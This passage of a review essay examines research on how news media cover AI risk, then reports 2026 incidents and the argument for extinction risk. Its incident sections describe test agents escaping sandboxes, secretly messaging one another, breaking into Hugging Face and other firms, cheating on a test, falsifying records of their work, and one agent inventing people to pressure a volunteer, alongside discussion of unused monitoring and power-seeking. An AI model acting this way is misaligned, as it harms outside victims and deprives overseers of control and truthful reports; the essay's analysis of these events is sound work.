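CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from a German research centre, also describes the general tone of coverage as optimistic. It probably relies on many of the same studies as Brause's review, so it adds little independent support.

Coverage of AI can become more hopeful and more fearful at the same time. CAIS counts Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of the New York Times among the studies that found optimism. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), the analysis also found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for better healthcare.

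*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded the articles and generally agreed closely. Most articles contained neither grand promises, such as comparisons of AI with fire or electricity, nor complaints that AI had disappointed, but the complaints were more common than the promises. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Only five mentioned a fear of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to human existence.

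Vicsek and colleagues call this coverage cautious, but other researchers might call it fairly positive, because benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 per cent of the articles and costs were more prominent in 37 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement with the earlier studies therefore comes from how researchers label the coverage. Coverage can be both positive and cautious, since a reporter can praise a product without claiming that it will transform the world.

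The newspapers also differed widely. Benefits dominated 58 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's articles, 38 per cent of the New York Times' and 29 per cent of the Washington Post's. The Journal supplied nearly half the sample. If the three papers had been weighted equally, benefits would have dominated about 42 per cent of articles and costs about 40 per cent.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

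The largest count of AI risks in the news comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find those that reported negative effects of AI and sort the effects into categories. This produced 16,312 articles from 27 countries. An article could count in more than one category:

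| Category of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, mostly economic harm and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six reported categories. The researchers started with twelve but reported only those the model identified reliably enough, so the ranking is incomplete.

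The table covers only articles that report something bad about AI, so existential risk makes up a smaller share of AI news as a whole. The researchers downloaded 42,853 articles containing a keyword related to AI, and about 1,180 of them, a little under 3 per cent, mentioned existential risk. The share would be higher among articles mainly about AI, since the keywords included "virtual reality" and some of the downloaded articles were barely about AI.

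The instructions to the model may also have contained a mistake. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, includes a prompt with categories much like those of the first study. The prompt defines "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because somebody pasted in part of the entry for ethical problems. If the first study used that prompt, the model had only the name of the category to guide it. Any effect was probably small, because in a test sample the model found at least 70 per cent of the existential risks that human coders had found, and the examples in the paper include the end of the human race.

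For the second paper, Allaham and colleagues analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a list of seven kinds of risk from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The list has no separate category for existential risk. The nearest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 14 per cent of articles in Australia, 20 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in Israel. This category also includes chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, so the share of articles about catastrophe is well below these figures. The figures are also not an independent check on the first study, because both samples came from the same news database over the same period.

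Coverage varied somewhat with an outlet's politics. In the 27-country study, 9.1 per cent of articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones. In the American part of the second study, left-leaning outlets that wrote about AI safety tended to describe weak guardrails on chatbots, and right-leaning ones extinction or loss of control.

A single category can also combine opposite complaints. The category of discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of articles in right-leaning American outlets and 25 per cent in left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets complained, for instance, that Google's Gemini had portrayed the country's founders as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets complained that mortgage software had turned down applicants of colour.

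These figures partly support critics such as Lennard, who think extinction stories crowd out stories about other harms. Up to October 2024, existential risk appeared in nearly four times as many articles as environmental harm. But economic harm, privacy and discrimination each appeared in far more articles than existential risk. The neglect of data centres' energy and water use may also have had nothing to do with extinction stories.

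The pictures used in AI coverage are less alarming than complaints about killer robots suggest. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images that accompanied articles on AI in six German print publications in 2019 and 2022–23. Most showed people rather than robots.

### North America compared with other regions

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied the lessons a reader might take from 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles dated from January 2022 to September 2024. GPT-4o and a Google model wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to keywords. Words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were unusually common in the North American morals, while "progress" and "cooperation" were unusually rare.

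To test whether North American reporters were especially worried about AI or wrote gloomily about everything, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles on other subjects. In North America, 33 per cent of the AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Elsewhere, 13 to 15 per cent of AI articles were negative, compared with 15 to 25 per cent of the others. North American news about AI was thus much more negative than AI news elsewhere, but less negative than other North American news.

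In a second test, the North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone. The adjustment is probably too large, because warning of a danger usually makes an article negative. The comparison with articles on other subjects is more convincing.

The difference between regions does not show which region's coverage is more accurate. The Chinese government controls or censors much of the country's press and wants AI to succeed, so Chinese coverage may be too positive. North American coverage may be too negative, or newspapers there may have more freedom to report failures.

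Studies of a few newspapers give a more mixed picture. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes how João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They rejected the common claim that journalists had systematically hyped AI. All three newspapers described conflicts among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. But they also presented AI as inevitable. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist AI.

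For *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, Paulo Ranieri read 104 articles from two Brazilian newspapers, again including Folha, and called the coverage superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. Both studies found the range of views too narrow, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Whether a newspaper needs more voices of "radical resistance", as Magalhães puts it, is partly a political judgement, and two coders could classify every article the same way and still disagree about it.

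### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Period | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, 3 US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Students | Benefits lead in 46%, costs in 37% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles that report negative effects | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against people | Existential risk in 7.2% |
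| Allaham and colleagues, 6 countries | 12,385 articles that report negative effects | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against people | AI safety and failures in 14% to 21% |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles on AI and 4,000 others, 12 outlets | January 2022 to September 2024 | Two language models, partly checked by people | North America more cautionary |

The period a study covers matters because the kind of AI in the news has changed. Coverage in the three American dailies grew until 2019, dipped, and then rose sharply in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the early studies that found optimism describe the years before then, when AI in the news often meant a company's new product. An early study of British headlines about ChatGPT and similar systems found both promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

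The choice of outlets can also change the result, as the gap between the Journal and the Post shows. Both of Allaham's samples leave out most paywalled articles because the researchers could download only free pages. They obtained about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the first study and under a fifth for the second. If subscribers get more business news and other readers get more alarming stories, these samples overstate how much of the coverage is alarming.

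The studies differ most in what the researchers counted. Vicsek and her colleagues compared benefits with costs, whereas Allaham and his colleagues first set aside every article without a negative effect. Only 38 per cent of the articles downloaded for the 27-country study reported any negative effect, so its results on their own could wrongly suggest that all AI news is bad.

Other researchers start from articles they already know to be about doom. Andrea Horvathova, in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, studied how British newspapers presented AI as an existential risk and who promoted the idea. This kind of close reading can show whose views dominate those articles, but not how common the articles are.

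A single scale from positive to negative also fits the debate badly. Someone who warns that AI could overpower humanity thinks it is very capable, while someone who calls it useless may not fear it at all. Anthis and colleagues instead grouped newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by topic and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found disputes over how people should build AI, whether it has anything like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), a comparison of English and Spanish news, lists "AI versus human" as one of six common narratives, alongside others about business and surveillance.

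None of the large samples runs past 2024, so they can't show what newspapers published after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and a claim that extinction stories are rare may be badly out of date. The averages also hide short bursts of coverage. If most of the 1,180 articles on existential risk appeared around the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023, a reader that spring would have seen the subject far more often than 7 per cent suggests.

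### Who gets quoted

In the three American dailies, 155 of the 208 articles quoted someone from a company. Researchers and engineers outside companies appeared in 134, politicians or officials in 35, and activists in only 8. The activists were the most critical, and seven of the eight articles they appeared in focused mainly on AI's drawbacks. Eight articles are too few to generalize from.

Vicsek and colleagues distinguished interested parties, who had a stake in the AI product under discussion, from outsiders. They counted university researchers who had built the product as interested parties, since they also want it to succeed. Benefits dominated 71 per cent of the articles that quoted only interested parties, 46 per cent of those that quoted both groups, and 12 per cent of those that quoted no interested party.

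The subject of each article may explain both who appeared in it and how positive it was, so these figures do not show that the sources changed the tone. A reporter covering a new medical scanner will naturally call its inventor, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call the lawyer. A researcher could test this by comparing articles about the same product on the same day, some with an outside expert and some without.

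Reporters can also disagree with their sources. Of the articles that quoted only interested parties, 21 per cent still focused mainly on AI's drawbacks, usually because the journalist supplied the criticism. The share was 38 per cent in the New York Times and 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal.

Companies have a practical advantage over other sources. In the 1980s the communication researcher Oscar Gandy used the term "information subsidy" for material that an organisation supplies to reporters at little or no cost, such as a press release, a briefing or a finished chart. This saves the reporter time and gives the supplier influence over the coverage. An AI company can offer interviews, early access to a model and test results that nobody else has, while an academic critic usually has to wait for a reporter to call.

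Companies that once supplied news of their AI products' abilities now also publish reports of the products' dangerous behaviour, and reporters can turn both into articles with little effort. A story can therefore be both industry-led and alarming. Critics who think such warnings serve as marketing should expect industry sources to dominate both kinds of coverage, but so should people who think the warnings are true, since the companies have the most access to the systems.

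### Threat as a news value

Journalists have long favoured bad news. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge listed negativity among the features that make an event more likely to become news. Readers share the preference, at least slightly. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), by Claire Robertson and colleagues, used data from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its visitors. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the rate of clicks by about 2.3 per cent. Upworthy was an unusual site, and few of its stories were about AI, but a newsroom that wants clicks has a reason to prefer the frightening version of a story.

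Nirit Weiss-Blatt applies this to AI. In work that Nielsen summarises, she describes an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasise possible extinction and so draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. In 2023 she also wrote about campaign groups that had tested phrases on members of the public to learn which made them most worried about AI.

Her examples are good evidence that alarmist stories exist and that some people work hard to produce them. They are weaker evidence about what is typical, since she chose them for being alarmist.

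The counts do not refute her, though, because they give every article equal weight. TIME's cover on "The End of Humanity" counts as much as a paragraph deep in a business section. If newspapers gave extinction 3 per cent of their AI articles but most of their front-page AI coverage, she would be right about what readers noticed. Testing this would require knowing where each article appeared and how many people read it, and the studies here measured neither.

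### Money behind the reporting

Weiss-Blatt's complaint about undisclosed donors applies to some reporters as well as to the people they quote. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career journalists in the basics of AI and pays them while they work in newsrooms such as TIME's. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has spent several hundred million dollars on reducing risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

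One objection is that readers may not know who pays the reporter. Another is that the donor influences coverage without dictating it, by choosing to train people who already worry about catastrophic risks and then teaching them which risks matter. Because Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, a critic also has reason to ask whether reporters would treat the company gently.

The centre says that its funders have no control over what the fellows write. Editors at the host newsroom still choose and check the stories, and a reporter who understands how models work should make fewer mistakes. The programme is much too small to explain the volume of AI coverage, although a few well-placed reporters could influence what others cover. A newsroom can easily meet the first objection by printing a line about the funding under each article. To meet the second, somebody would have to compare the fellows'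 articles with their colleagues' on the same subject, and no such comparison seems to exist.

Such funding can also leave newsrooms dependent on someone whose business they may need to investigate, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism, and his family's foundation had given or promised money to ProPublica and Vox. The ProPublica money was for reporting on biosecurity and pandemics, and the Vox money was for a project at Future Perfect, a section inspired by effective altruism. ProPublica later returned what it had received, and Vox suspended the project.

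AI companies also pay news organisations, usually far more than any fellowship costs. OpenAI has bought the right to use articles from the Associated Press, the Financial Times and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. News Corp's deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 OpenAI helped pay for Axios to open local newsrooms in four American cities. The New York Times has the opposite interest, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles without permission.

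The evidence on owners suggests that it is hard to guess how such payments affect coverage. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the Washington Post, and Amazon sells AI services. Yet the Post was the most critical of the three newspapers in Vicsek's sample. That sample predates the licensing deals, so it can't show whether they changed coverage. A fair critic would ask for disclosure from the fellow whose salary comes from a donor worried about extinction, the newspaper that sells its archive to OpenAI and the newspaper that is suing the company.

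### Campaigns for and against alarm

Organisations that want the public to worry about AI have had large sums to spend. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. Two years later the institute organised the open letter that called for a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports political candidates who favour AI safeguards.

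Opponents of strict AI rules also have money to campaign with. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A related group then planned a $10 million advertising campaign for a single, lighter set of national rules. These amounts do not show which side spends more overall, because much of the money from safety donors goes to technical research, and companies also lobby through their own staff and trade associations.

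Some opponents of alarm about AI have spread alarm themselves. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Opponents, including a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that the bill could send software developers to prison. An analysis for the Brookings Institution called this a misrepresentation, since the threat of prison in earlier drafts was for lying to the state in a sworn statement. Anyone could check the claim about prison against the bill's text, whereas nobody could check the disasters that the bill's supporters imagined. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

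Companies have also said different things to different audiences. In May 2023 Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction and asked the US Senate to regulate AI. The next month TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to weaken its planned AI law, partly by arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Altman's warnings concerned future systems. But reporters who relied only on his public statements would have missed what the company was requesting privately.

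US officials have also criticised talk of AI's dangers. In February 2025 the vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the New York Times reported that he still held many AI investments, though he denied any conflict of interest.

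Some of the people reporters might quote face pressure not to speak. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Some of them denied that he was and called the subpoenas intimidation. If small organisations decide that criticism is too expensive, reporters will find it harder to quote anyone outside the industry, and a later content analysis will show that these critics are missing but not why.

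### What a count of stories leaves out

A coder records a mention of extinction the same way whether the danger is real or imaginary. A count can show that newspapers mentioned existential risk in 7 per cent of their articles on AI's harms, but not whether the right share was 1 per cent or 50, because researchers have no expert consensus on extinction to measure coverage against, as Boykoff and Boykoff had for climate change.

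Tone is no better as a measure of accuracy. If a company admits that its agents broke into another firm's computers, a correct report will be negative. Studies of hype have the same problem. In the first half of 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers thought it was time to lower expectations of AI, and other articles in Vicsek's sample described progress as slow and gradual. Vicsek and her colleagues approve of this restraint, and the researchers may well have been right about exaggerated products then on sale. But ChatGPT appeared that November, and AI has since improved so quickly that many of those cautious articles now look like poor guides to what was coming.

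## Evidence of hazard that does not depend on the press

Some evidence of danger from AI would exist even if no newspaper had mentioned AI in 2026. That July, the AI company Hugging Face found an intruder in its computers, and OpenAI had the logs of the agents responsible. A British government institute noticed unexplained data leaving its network. Records like these could supply the independent measure of danger that studies of news content lack. But many of them belong to companies that sell AI, so it matters who vouches for each record and how much they could see. A developer's report of its own failure is stronger evidence if a victim who hadn't heard the developer's version confirms it. Confirmation from outside investigators who can read the raw logs is stronger still, and confirmation from a court or regulator that can demand the logs is strongest.

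### Incident databases

Researchers who want to count AI's harms often use one of two public databases. Both are poor checks on the press because they are compiled from news reports.

The AI Incident Database collects news stories that people submit and groups those about the same event into one incident. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the number of incidents grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the growth, so the count may overstate how fast harm is increasing. Atherton also thinks that news reports capture only a fraction of the harm people experience.

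The AI Incident Database's editors write that in most cases their decision to list something "turns on whether someone is alleging" that it meets their criteria. This is close to Spector and Kitsuse's definition of a social problem, which requires a complaint but not a proven condition. The editors' rule is sensible for volunteers who can't inspect the systems involved, but it means the database's count of incidents can rise either because AI does more harm or because more people complain about it.

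Aviation has a better system for learning from accidents than AI does. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases lack investigators like those who examine air accidents, and cites critics who say media reports contain too little detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other database and has automated most of the work. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models pick out the events in which AI did harm or plausibly could, and summarise each from three articles. The OECD does not verify the articles. It warns that the monitor is likely to treat articles that appear after the first four days as a separate event, so a story that returns to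 the news may count twice.

The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. The entry lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", but the models committed the break-ins rather than detecting them.

If a researcher used either database to calculate R, the growth in stories divided by the growth in events, both halves of the ratio would come from the news. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI accidents for no good reason, the databases would record more accidents, so R would stay nearer to 1 than it should and the coverage would look more proportionate than it was. Studies of news coverage can also draw on the databases. Allaham and colleagues took some of their search terms from 2,724 articles about 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database,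 so their results are not fully independent of it.

The databases measure attention better than they measure harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A count of harm that doesn't depend on editors would need a duty to report incidents. Booth notes that the European Union's AI Act and a California law now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

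### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff examined more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The staff did not know who was behind the agents or which model they used. The agents had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but the staff found no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads.

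On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by the company's own agents. The next day they connected this activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. Hugging Face had already published its account, before it knew who was responsible, which is evidence against the claim that OpenAI invented the attack to advertise its models.

The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill, and most of those responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for each other, got online, and broke into Hugging Face in search of help with the test. Some also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research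 computers.

The test made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the test also checked how a solver got the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

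Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though all the falsification the investigators found was small in scale.

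OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. This slight difference has little bearing on how dangerous the behaviour was, but it suggests that METR was not simply repeating what OpenAI had told it.

But METR was less independent than an air accident investigator. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis, and describe such AI help as often unreliable. OpenAI says agents running the same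 model had played a smaller part in the attack.

METR also acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its wording, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most to anyone worried about extinction.

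Several facts make the incident less alarming than it sounds in a bare summary. OpenAI had not given these agents the protections it builds into its public products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, though a company running tens of thousands of agents at once might still see a few try. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Hugging Face, as the victim, had little reason to excuse it.

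OpenAI's conduct is less reassuring. It was not running its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests, although it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had also noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who restarted the tests in July did not understand what that meant.

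### Intrusions found by Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything, so the public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic looked for them and disclosed them.

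Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a newer model published malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

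Anthropic describes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). That is reasonable where the model had no sign that its target was real. It is less convincing for the first case, in which the model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them. Anthropic also notes that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Meta has admitted that its agents also hacked an outside organisation, so the problem is not limited to one developer's methods.

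On 28 July, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had run hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, but says they were not separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. In the worst, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of these actions caused real-world harm.

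AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without leaving the exercise. But agents also acted this way in runs where they had everything they needed, and AISI cannot yet say how far they were treating real people as characters in a fictional scenario. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior". This term describes the agents better than the "rogue" in his title, because a genie grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted.

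This government evidence is unusual because AISI was reporting its own mistake. The table compares the support for each account.

| Case | Who ran the test and reported on it | Confirmation by those affected | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face described the attack before it knew the culprit | METR and Redwood Research, within limits agreed with OpenAI |
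| Three intrusions | Anthropic, with a contractor | Two of the three victims were reached and had noticed nothing | Anthropic was discussing a review with METR |
| Actions on the live internet | AISI | GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that agents had broken its rules | AISI planned a review by METR |

None of these is a finding by an authority that could force a company to hand over its logs. METR also appears in every row, so it will soon be the main outside source on all three cases, and a mistake in its methods could affect all of them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious.

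The incidents can't be used to estimate how often AI agents misbehave. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI used difficult exercises with internet access and counted lesser offences as well as break-ins, while Anthropic counted only break-ins across a much wider range of tests. None of these figures applies to ordinary chatbot use, such as planning a holiday.

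### Harm, disobedience and extinction

People cite evidence like this to argue that present AI systems cause harm, that they sometimes act outside their authorisation, and that future systems could cause human extinction. The evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

Cases outside the laboratory leave no reasonable doubt that present AI systems cause harm. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a system that scored applications for risk. Investigative journalists helped to expose the scandal, but the Dutch data protection authority later examined the system itself, ruled that its use of nationality was discriminatory and fined the tax authority. At the end of 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of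 6,700 such images an hour and reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. Scams and fake videos are also increasing, although those figures come from the AI Incident Database.

The summer's incidents show that AI systems sometimes act outside their authorisation. One confirmed case is enough to show this, and the developer, the victim and outside investigators all support the account of the Hugging Face attack. Misconfigured tests and missing safeguards help explain why the agents acted as they did, but the agents still exceeded their authorisation. These conditions limit how far one can generalise, since in all the cases described here somebody had told the agents to hack something.

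The incidents are much weaker evidence of an extinction risk. One would expect badly contained hacking agents to attack the wrong target now and then whether or not AI poses a grave long-term danger, because software built to break into computers will do so when it has the opportunity. The agents' habit of recruiting each other and falsifying records is more informative, since fewer sceptics would have predicted it, but that behaviour is still far from causing human extinction.

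### The argument for extinction

The case that advanced AI could cause human extinction rests mostly on an argument about systems that don't yet exist. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. It divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold.

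| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build very capable AI agents that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those agents seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
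| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The fourth step rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess will both do better with more computing power, and neither can succeed if somebody switches it off. A capable enough system might therefore resist control to finish a harmless task, even if it has no hatred of anybody.

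Carlsmith's method is useful because it shows where people disagree. A sceptic who accepts all his figures except the third and fifth, and puts each of those at 10 per cent, gets a total of 0.3 per cent, while a pessimist who puts both at 80 per cent gets 21 per cent. Differing on two judgements that nobody can test directly is enough to produce most of the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the other forecasters' 30.5 per cent.

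The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the fourth step. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. That looks like a small case of instrumental convergence, but the task was hacking, which usually involves collecting credentials. The attack is mildly reassuring about the fifth step. The agents got in one another's way, some refused to take part, and Hugging Face cut them off within days. A more capable group might have coordinated better, but we can't tell from the logs how much better.

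Critics also object to the argument as a whole because its list of steps covers only one route to disaster, which people can interrupt at many points, for example by refusing to deploy a system after an accident. Carlsmith's figures are supposed to account for such responses, but judging whether they do so adequately involves guessing about politics as much as about computers.

### What researchers believe

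Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023. They wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and 2,778 of them replied, or about 15 per cent. In one question, they asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but some people gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16 per cent.

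The question includes outcomes that everyone survives, so the 5 per cent is not a forecast of extinction. Other respondents gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The two groups may have happened to differ, but more probably many respondents had no settled estimate and the mention of control made the danger more vivid.

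The low response rate is another weakness. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were busy working on the problem, and answers from the missing 85 per cent could in principle move the median almost anywhere. Researchers who build AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society. In a survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument for the danger. Many of the researchers whose estimates newspapers quote may therefore never have considered it.

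But the surveys do show that the press coverage of 2023 did not produce the researchers' concern. AI Impacts had already asked the same question in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release and almost a year before the extinction statement that made headlines around the world. The response rate was 17 per cent, and the median was again 5 per cent.

Professional forecasters are more sceptical. In the study that produced the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent, AI specialists gave a median of 3 per cent for extinction by 2100, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters have since proved to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. They gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This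 is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on what AI will be able to do, but they could still be right that it is unlikely to cause extinction.

### The international review and its critics

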